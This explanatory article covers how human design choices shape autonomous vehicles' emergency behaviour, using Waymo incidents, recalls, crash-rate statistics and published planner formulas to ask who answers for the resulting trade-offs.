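# How human design choices decide what self-driving cars do in emergencies, and who answers for them

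## How a self-driving car reaches a decision in an emergency

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes with no person at the controls. Engineers call the hardware and software that do all the driving an automated driving system. The system works only within its operating domain (formally, its "operational design domain"), which is the roads, speeds, weather and times of day its developer allows. Waymo, an American company that has sold driverless taxi rides since 2020, reported more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

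Self-driving cars cover so many miles that some emergencies are bound to happen. A child runs into the road, or a lorry sheds its load, and within about a second the car brakes, swerves or does neither. Somebody may get hurt, and people then ask who made the choice. The answer depends a good deal on what the software was doing in that second.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

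| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person | Person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Person | Person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System, on any road and in any conditions |

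The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and hold its speed for an hour, but it is still only assisting the driver. According to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a person using Level 2 must stay fully engaged throughout, while an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) is meant to do the whole driving task within its operating domain without a driver's involvement. Level 3 is an awkward middle case because the person may look away but must respond when the system requests it. "Driverless" here means Level 4 or 5 with nobody on board who is expected to step in.

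SAE International's levels of automation depend on the roles the designers intended for the driver and the system, regardless of what either does on a particular trip. SAE points out that a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The levels also exclude automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, because it intervenes only briefly before returning full control to the driver. Avoiding crashes is part of an automated driving system's task, so its emergency braking counts as driving rather than driver assistance.

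In some cars, the person inside has no way to help. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. They have no conventional steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which are also based on the system handling every driving task. The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

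### One emergency, step by step

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving north at 17 mph on 24th Street in Santa Monica, California, just after dropping a passenger at an elementary school. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth on its far side, moved toward its front and hurried across the street through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo braked and struck her near its front-right headlight, by which point she had crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The NTSB had not determined a cause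 when it published the report in March. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact.

**Sensing.** Waymo's cars carry three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings by timing the return of laser pulses. Cameras capture colour and lettering, which allows the car to read traffic lights and signs. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Software merges the three streams into one picture, but none of these sensors could detect a child standing behind a Suburban.

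The perception software turns the merged readings into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and class, usually with a probability attached. A shape at the edge of a bumper might be a pedestrian with probability 0.6 and a swinging car door with probability 0.3. A summary of a Waymo talk by AI Engineer describes the engineers' view of such a scene as made up of cars, pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights and intersections. The list does not usually record a person's age, the worth of their life, or whether they are to blame for being in the road. Developers choose the classes, and might well add a separate one for children, who dart out more than adults do.

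**Predicting.** The software computes where each object may be over the next few seconds, again with probabilities. The queue will most likely stay put. A person half out from behind a bumper may continue across the lane, stop or turn back.

**Generating trajectories.** The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning as a whole into the route, the behaviour (follow, yield, change lane) and the trajectory, which is a candidate path with a speed at each point. In an emergency, the planner mainly has to choose a trajectory. The candidates might be to keep going, brake gently, brake as hard as the tyres allow, or brake while steering right. According to the review, a good trajectory avoids collisions and doesn't hold the car up by yielding too much. These aims conflict,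 so a developer has to balance them even for the calmest drive.

**Scoring.** Many planners strike that balance with a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a score; the car drives the one with the lowest. A bare version looks like this:

cost = w_R × p × h + w_D × d

Here p is the probability of a collision and h is the harm expected from it, so p × h is the risk. Disruption, d, covers the jolt to passengers and the chance that the driver behind fails to stop. The two w's are weights that set how much one aim counts against the other. The table shows the calculation for two moments, using invented figures and keeping w_D at 1.

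| Moment | Trajectory | p | h | d | Cost if w_R = 1 | Cost if w_R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear shape at the bumper | Keep going | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Unclear shape at the bumper | Brake hard | 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Child in the lane | Keep going | 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 9.00 | 27.00 |
| Child in the lane | Brake hard | 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 2.60 | 5.80 |

At the first moment, a car with a risk weight of 1 keeps going and a car with a risk weight of 3 brakes, although the street and the sensor readings are identical. By the second moment, both cars brake. The weight changes the decision only while the evidence is weak, but those tenths of a second determine how fast the car is moving when it reaches the child.

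Real formulas have more terms. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test system, built on the open-source driving software Autoware, whose planner minimises collision risk together with deviation from the car's intended path, within the vehicle's physical limits. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a somewhat different system, in which a trained model generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. The company gives no formula or weights, so the table illustrates how a scored planner behaves and does not reconstruct what happened on 24th Street.

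A developer may also set an emergency threshold, a condition that must hold before the system brakes or steers hard. For example, the probability of a collision within two seconds might have to exceed 0.3. Lowering this number makes the car brake earlier but also causes more false alarms, in which the car stops abruptly in moving traffic for a hazard that is not there.

A controller turns the chosen trajectory into a steering angle and a brake pressure. The process then repeats with new sensor readings, typically ten or more times a second. At 17 mph, a car that plans ten times a second travels about 76 centimetres between plans.

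If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road, going from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres. Stopping completely from 17 mph takes 4.1 metres. The car would therefore have stopped short of the girl if it had begun to brake half a metre sooner, which is less than it travels in one turn of the loop. These figures are approximate because they leave out the time that brakes need to build up pressure. Still, they show that a small difference in settings can separate a collision from a near miss.

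Not every car has these separate stages. In a pure "end-to-end" design, one large neural network turns camera images into steering commands without producing a list of objects for an engineer to inspect. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. The difference in design matters when asking who chose what, because an end-to-end network need not contain any single number that a person set to balance a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's comfort.

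### The trolley and the tunnel

A much older puzzle shaped public debate about self-driving cars. In 1967 the English philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named this the trolley problem, and philosophers have used variants of it to ask when it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save several.

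Jason Millar, a philosopher then at Carleton University in Ottawa, set out the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a self-driving car along a single-lane mountain road toward a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. The second question had received far less attention, but Millar thought it just as important. Millar denied that technical skill gives designers the authority to make what is, for the passenger, an end-of-life decision.

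The Santa Monica case was little like the tunnel problem. The thought experiment offers two options, each with a certain outcome. On 24th Street, every outcome had a probability, the options included braking at many different strengths, and nobody inside the car stood to die. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether cases like the tunnel should guide design at all, but the thought experiment does show why timing matters. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* points out that an override button would not solve the problem, because the passenger may have no time to press it. In that case, either someone has made the decision beforehand or the car makes it during the emergency.

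### Two readings of the same second

On the first reading, the car carries out encoded trade-offs, which are balances between competing aims that people fixed in the system beforehand, knowingly or not. In the last second, the car calculates but makes no new judgement. The explanation for what it did therefore lies in meetings, test results and settings from months before.

On the second reading, the machine forms its own moral judgement at that moment. This is more plausible than it was in 2014. Waymo says that its larger models let the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant in a scene. Its cars also use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to interpret things like a police officer's hand signals. If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, that model can prompt the car to turn around. If no engineer wrote a rule for burning vehicles,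 it is fair to ask whose judgement led the car to turn around.

For emergencies, though, the engineering so far supports the first reading. Waymo reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so the component that comes closest to deliberating does not control the brakes. The onboard validation layer also blocks any trajectory that breaks a physical limit or a traffic law. Even *ReAL-AD* (2025), a research system meant to reason about driving as people do, limits its language model to a list of emergency actions that the researchers wrote: brake at once, park, or take no action. This does not refute the second reading, because models get faster and a person who picks from a fixed list still makes a choice. Whether a machine could meet the conditions for moral agency is a separate question from how the software runs.

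Another possibility, besides the two readings, is that training produces behaviour that nobody chose and that involves no judgement by the machine. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm that no person can fairly be held responsible for.

The first reading has the advantage of being testable. If people encoded the trade-off, a different human choice should make the car behave differently on the same street. One such choice in Santa Monica was the operating domain, which included a street by a school at drop-off time. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone, where the limit rose to 25, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car had shown appropriate caution for the location. Whoever tunes a planner also chooses its weights and thresholds. Where training replaces written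 rules, people choose the examples, rewards and penalties from which the network learns. Priorities for unavoidable crashes, the choice that the tunnel problem made famous, may not have mattered on 24th Street, since hard braking was the best course for everyone there.

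## Choosing where and how fast the car drives, and how safe it must be

On 24th Street, how much hard braking could help depended on how fast the Waymo was going when the girl came out from behind the Suburban. People at Waymo had chosen the street, the hour and the limits on the speed the software could pick. Developers make such choices early, and in doing so determine which emergencies can happen. A car that keeps to city streets won't encounter a lorry tyre tumbling down a freeway, and one that stays in its depot during storms won't have to estimate the depth of a flooded underpass.

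### Twenty metres of road

Suppose that an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. The system takes 0.5 seconds to detect it and apply the brakes, which then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The distance that the car needs to stop has two parts:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. At 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, the car covers 5.6 metres before the brakes act and another 8.9 metres while they work, so it stops in 14.5 metres. If the car needs more than the D metres available, it hits the obstacle at this speed:

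impact speed = √(v² − 2 × a × (D − v × t))

| Speed when the obstacle appears | Distance before the brakes act | Distance needed to stop | Result with 20 m available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 14.5 m | Stops 5.5 m short |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 19.6 m | Stops just short |
| 35 mph | 7.8 m | 25.3 m | Hits at about 19 mph |
| 45 mph | 10.1 m | 39.0 m | Hits at about 36 mph |

The car that starts at 45 mph hits with about three and a half times the energy of the car that starts at 35 mph. At 35 mph, better software could still prevent the collision by reacting within 0.16 seconds. At 45 mph, the car would still hit the obstacle at 25 mph even if it braked the instant the obstacle appeared. Swerving would hardly help, since only half a second remains after the reaction time, and a sharp turn of the wheel moves the car about 60 centimetres sideways in that time. Whoever allowed 45 mph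 on a street where people can step out 20 metres ahead had therefore decided the outcome before the planner evaluated any trajectories.

A car's safe speed depends on how far ahead its sensors can see. With a clear view of 60 metres, the car could stop comfortably even from 45 mph. A developer can therefore cap the speed on a whole class of roads or have the planner slow down wherever parked vehicles block the view. The second option delays passengers less, but it works only if the software recognises that something could be hidden there.

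### Closed lanes on the freeway

By the same formula, a car at 65 mph needs about 75 metres to stop, five times as far as at 25 mph. The longer stopping distance puts people working on foot behind traffic cones at greater risk, and Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into coned-off work areas in 2026.

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them, so the recall consisted of a software update, which began on 16 June. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June. Waymo reported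 these details to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars entered the construction zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the zones. In terms of a cost function, a car with the first fault treats some other hazard as worse than the closed lane. The remedy gave construction zones higher priority, improved the cars' ability to recognise them, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo thus acknowledged that a trade-off encoded in its software was wrong, and changed it. Because Waymo wrote "and/or", its explanation leaves open how many of the cars recognised the zone and drove in anyway.

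The change did not solve the problem. Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

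On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and Potter found no timetable for lifting it.

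Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, a problem the company was still working to remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other covers junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished an update for this problem on 6 November. At the end of the month, the only fix for the closed-lane problem was to keep all 4,488 driverless cars off freeways, as Rivers reported.

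These events support the view that people set the car's priorities, but they also show that people's control is limited. Engineers changed the priority and the recognition software in June, yet cars were entering closed lanes again by October. A developer can be responsible for a trade-off even if its first attempt to correct it fails.

### What a narrower operating domain does, and what it costs

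When a developer cannot yet fix a behaviour, it can keep its cars out of situations where that behaviour is dangerous, as Waymo did with floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mph limit, detected water that might be impassable, and carried on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, with this restriction as the interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

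The restriction did not make the cars any better at handling floods, so a car that came upon one in a place the map had not excluded might still have driven on. Narrowing the domain reduces encounters with a hazard only to the extent that the developer knows where the hazard will be. A storm can arrive halfway through a ride, and a road crew can put out cones before anybody updates a map. Cars entered even the Phoenix closures in April, which the authorities had planned in advance.

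A narrower domain also has drawbacks, most obviously longer trips. A five-mile trip takes about 12 minutes at a steady 25 mph and under 9 minutes at 35 mph. A car that drives much slower than surrounding traffic can also provoke risky overtaking.

A freeway ban also moves some risk to other roads. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles on city streets. At that rate, we would expect about two injury crashes if the ban pushed three million miles of travel onto those streets. The ban reduces injuries overall only if the same travel on freeways would have caused more, and Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles to tell. Some passengers will take a human-driven car on the freeway instead, which brings back the ordinary risk of human driving. The ban may well be right, since a car at speed among road workers could kill several people at once, but it protects road crews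 partly by increasing the risk to pedestrians, cyclists and drivers at city junctions.

Stopping whenever the system is unsure can also cause problems. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out the traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before going on. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at dark junctions while human drivers went round them. No Waymo crashed, and the company later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who writes about trust in autonomous systems, describes this in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) as a failsafe working as intended. It did prevent crashes, but a fire engine behind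 one of those cars would have been delayed. Whoever decided how often the cars should ask for help, and how many staff should be available to answer, made that trade-off in advance.

Regulators and local officials also help set these boundaries. In California the DMV approves the operating domain, and Waymo attached the approved statement and map to a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Sierra Daily News reported that newer state rules also let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must stay out of, or leave if they are already inside. If a car gets into trouble on an approved street, both the company and the regulator had a part in putting it there.

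### Comparing crash rates

Once a developer has chosen a domain, somebody has to decide whether the system is safe enough to drive in it. The most intuitive test is to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

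The 82% figure compares Waymo's rate of injury crashes with an estimated rate for human drivers. Waymo counts every crash in its mandatory reports to NHTSA in which its car made contact with something and a person was hurt, whoever was at fault. That gives 0.67 crashes per million miles. For the human rate, its researchers take police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. They then raise the figure because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The result is 3.77 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 82% lower.

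Correcting for unreported crashes noticeably affects the result. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. The comparison would remain favourable under any plausible correction.

Other limits matter more when interpreting the 82% figure. The human benchmark covers city streets but excludes freeways, so the figure does not show whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on freeways, where the cars kept entering closed lanes. It also combines several years of software versions, so it does not measure the current version alone. Waymo can adjust for location but not time of day, and its main cities get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

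Deaths are even rarer, with American drivers causing a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would cause roughly three over the distance Waymo has covered. That is too few for a reliable comparison, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It partly fills the gap with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo system. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can test events that are too rare to study with road data, but the results depend on how realistically it represents the system and everyone else on the road.

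All of this comes from a company with an interest in the answer, although it publishes its data and its methods have been peer reviewed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, provided an independent check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read each crash report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. The cars' rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

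The close agreement on injuries, 81% and 82%, is reassuring because the two groups calculated their figures differently and covered different periods. The results vary more from city to city. IIHS found that the rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. It could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. A regulator could not hold the whole industry to a crash-rate standard using only the data that companies must now provide.

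### The attentive driver in Santa Monica

The average human driver is a rather low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or reading a message. A reference driver, which is a model of a human driver used to judge the system's performance, can exclude such people. Waymo's model, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the hazard when it develops, though no real person drives like that all the time.

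Engineers reconstruct an event and work out what a modelled driver would have done in the car's place. The model needs at least a response time, which begins when the hazard becomes apparent, and a pattern of braking or steering. Engineers then calculate whether the modelled driver would have collided and, if so, at what speed. This method suits single events, which a crash rate cannot be used to assess.

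After its car struck the girl on 24th Street, Waymo published such a comparison. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, while the car hit her at under 6 mph.

If the modelled driver also approached at 17 mph and braked at 7 metres per second every second, that driver must have braked over only 1.3 metres to hit at 14 mph, while the Waymo braked over 3.6 metres. Under these assumptions, Waymo is claiming that its car began to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have, which is the time a car takes to cover the 2.3-metre difference at 17 mph. That is believable, because the car doesn't need time to move a foot between pedals. But the margin is small enough that a modest change in the assumed human response time would alter the result considerably.

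The assumption about approach speed before the girl appeared matters more. By calculation, a human driver with the same slower response, approaching at 13 mph, would have stopped before reaching her if she had come into view at the same distance. This holds for any response time between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds. Driving 4 mph slower would therefore have protected her more than the machine's quicker reaction.

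There were good reasons for such caution. Besides the school itself, NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agency's inquiry covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off times, including their speed. The comparison with a model of an attentive driver is weak on this point because it tests only the reaction to an emergency, whereas a careful driver also tries not to arrive at one too fast. On the known facts, Waymo's car probably reacted better than a person would have, but it may have been going faster than a careful person would have driven.

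### "Careful and competent"

British law uses almost those words. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. The "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver and, because it includes care as well as skill, arguably higher than that of a merely attentive driver. Applying it to 24th Street would raise the question of approach speed from the start.

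The crash rate of careful and competent drivers is hard to measure because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo gives the same reason for not calculating a crash rate for its attentive driver. Its existing figures still allow a rough comparison. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the average human rate, so careful drivers would outperform it only if they avoided more than 82% of the injury crashes that average drivers have, including those that other people cause. Some drivers may manage that, but it would be remarkable for a whole group.

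The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also use a competent human as the standard. The new regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026, because the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle rules gives member countries six months to object after being notified of a new regulation. The United States does not belong to that agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Somebody must turn a phrase like "competent human" into numbers before an engineer can use it. The guidance in an older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping on motorways, does this for cases where another car cuts in ahead. It describes a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In the 25-mph example, with the obstacle 20 metres away and the same brakes, that driver would cover almost 13 metres before braking and hit the obstacle at about 11 mph. The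 automated car in the table stops with 5.5 metres to spare.

An automated car that only matched this reference driver would therefore meet the standard and still hit someone it could have avoided. A human benchmark is useful for deciding whether to allow a system on the road, but engineers should not treat it as a target once the system can do better.

### Writing the argument down

A developer also has to judge a system's safety before it has driven enough miles to have a crash record. It does this with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says its safety case aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Before it deploys a system without a driver, the company sorts possible hazards by type, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses its claims and evidence against them. It later uses crash data from the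 road to check the process.

In a hypothetical safety case for freeway driving, a company might claim that its cars stay out of closed lanes and support the claim with simulations of past closures and runs on a test track. Its criterion might be no more than one entry per 10,000 closures encountered. If the fleet passes 500 closures a night, it could enter a closed lane once every 20 nights and still meet the criterion. Someone has to decide that this rate is acceptable. That decision encodes a trade-off as much as any weight in the planner does, and it is easier to find afterwards because it is written down.

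The developer usually writes the safety case as well, so its value depends on whether anyone without a stake in the launch can test it. Waymo must have been satisfied with its evidence when it returned to freeways on 25 June. The closed-lane incidents that followed suggest either that the evidence was too weak or that the criteria allowed more than the DMV would accept.

### Whether an average can justify a trade-off

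The crash statistics give good reason to allow Waymo's cars on the city streets where they operate, but they do not show that any particular setting in those cars is right. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's crash rate implies about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the human benchmark rate. If one badly chosen setting had caused 20 of the 182, correcting it would have prevented those crashes but raised the overall reduction only from 82% to 84%, a change few readers would notice.

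To judge a braking threshold or a speed cap, one has to compare the system with the same system under a different setting, rather than with human drivers. None of the closed-lane incidents on freeways that autumn led to a collision, so even a crash rate that covered freeways would have missed them. The DMV sensibly acted anyway, because cars kept driving into places where people were working.

An average can also improve while one group becomes worse off. Waymo partly addresses this by breaking down its results. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists than the human benchmark. On those streets, the gains do not seem to have made people outside the car less safe. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it does not show whether the same is true for freeway road crews.

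Slotkin argues that demanding perfection from self-driving cars leads to more deaths. Nearly every driver believes they are better than average, so people compare the car with an idealised version of themselves and reject one that is safer than actual drivers. About 115 people die on American roads on an average day, and most of these deaths don't make the news. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study in which deploying a system only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

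This is a strong argument about when to start, but a weaker defence of running cars with a known fault, because a developer can often correct the fault, or keep the cars away from situations that trigger it, without suspending the whole service. Waymo, for example, kept its city service running while its cars stayed off freeways. Crash rates also don't capture how machine errors, unlike human ones, can be shared through software. One person misreading a row of cones doesn't cause other drivers to misread it, but seven Waymos made the same kind of mistake on 18 May because they ran the same software. A shared fault can do damage across a whole fleet before anyone notices it, though a good correction reaches every car within days.

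It would therefore be reasonable to require a system to be clearly safer than the human driving it replaces before it is allowed on the road. Careful drivers are the better benchmark wherever their safety can be measured. Once the system is on the road, its developer should have to justify each important setting against the alternatives the same car could have used. This is more than anyone asks of human drivers, but developers can choose how the car is set up, while drivers can't choose to have shorter reaction times.

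## Choosing how the car weighs one person's risk against another's

A lower speed protects nearly everyone on a street, but many other settings protect one person by putting another at greater risk. When a car moves left to give a cyclist more room, its passengers come closer to oncoming traffic, and somebody has to decide how far it should move. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, argued that such decisions are made in setting the car's objective, the quantity its software maximises or minimises. Roff thought it absurd to give a car a moral duty not to kill anyone, but sensible to question the engineers who chose its objective. On this argument, someone must define what counts as right before the software can calculate the right action.

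An objective that improves the average outcome can still leave one group worse off. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a system designed to minimize crashes could shift harm from people inside vehicles to pedestrians and cyclists. To check for this, an auditor has to look at how the software weighs each person's risk.

### Acting on a belief

Roff expected self-driving cars to rely on a "partially observed Markov decision process". This is a mathematical model for making a series of decisions without full knowledge of the situation. It has six parts:

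- the states that the world might be in, such as "child behind the van" and "nobody behind the van";
- the actions available, such as slowing down or keeping going;
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another;
- the observations that the sensors might report, and how likely each report is in each state;
- a reward or cost for taking each action in each state;
- a discount, which makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

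"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. "Partially observed" means that the system never sees the state itself. It works instead from a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates that belief with every new observation. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. Its value is the total discounted reward that the system can expect from following it:

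V(b) = expected sum of δ^t × r(s_t, a_t), starting from belief b

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and δ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

Suppose that a car is approaching a parked van, and that the system gives a 2% probability to a child standing behind it. The lidar then reports movement under the van. If it gives such a report 90% of the time when a child is there and 5% of the time when nobody is, the probability rises to 27%:

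0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

Suppose slowing down removes the danger but carries a penalty of 1 unit for lost time. If the car keeps going and a child is there, it hits the child one time in ten. If the engineer sets the penalty for a collision at 100 units, the expected penalty for keeping going is 0.27 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.7, so the car slows down. At 30 units, the expected penalty is about 0.8, so the car keeps going. The 27% chance that a child is there comes from the sensors and from tests of their reliability. Sensors can't measure how bad a collision is compared with lost time, so a person has to choose that penalty.

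Working out the best policy for a real street takes far too much computing, so engineers simplify the problem and can no longer guarantee that the car will take the best action. Roff adds that engineers choose how to combine conflicting aims. With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one aim can outweigh any loss in another, whereas a fixed limit rules out some losses entirely.

### A planner that counts everyone's risk

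Waymo has not published its formula or weights, but researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have published theirs. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that combines a weighted sum with a limit. The researchers released the code, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their work in 2023. TUM (2023) announced the planner as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making an either/or choice. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives a fuller account.

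The planner first generates a fixed number of trajectories, each covering the next two seconds. They combine different final speeds with different final distances to the left or right of the car's intended path. The planner starts again every tenth of a second.

The planner then estimates the probability of hitting each other road user at each moment along each trajectory. A neural network predicts a cyclist's position, for example, as a two-dimensional bell curve centered on the most likely spot. The planner adds up the part of the curve that the car's shape would cover. The probability is high if the car would pass through the middle of the curve and low if it would only clip the edge.

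These probabilities are the weakest part of the method. They allow for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for errors in detecting people or locating the car. Geisslinger also notes that the bell curves spread into places where nobody could drive, which makes the calculated probability of a collision too low. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used the same network in a later planner and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence. Every later step depends on these probabilities, so careful ethical weights can't make up for an error when the network predicts the wrong position for a cyclist.

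The planner multiplies each collision probability, p, by the expected harm, H, to get the risk at that moment, and keeps the highest value:

R = the largest value of p × H over the next two seconds

It doesn't add together the risks at different moments, because that would count the same possible collision more than once. For example, a car that might hit a cyclist after 1.0 seconds and might still hit them after 1.1 seconds faces one possible collision.

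### Putting a number on harm

To estimate harm, the planner first works out how abruptly a crash would change each party's speed. For party A in a collision with party B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Take a car of 1,800 kg at 10 metres per second that hits a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second, where rider and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by 10.6 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The lighter party takes twenty times the jolt because it has a twentieth of the mass.

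A second formula turns the jolt into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

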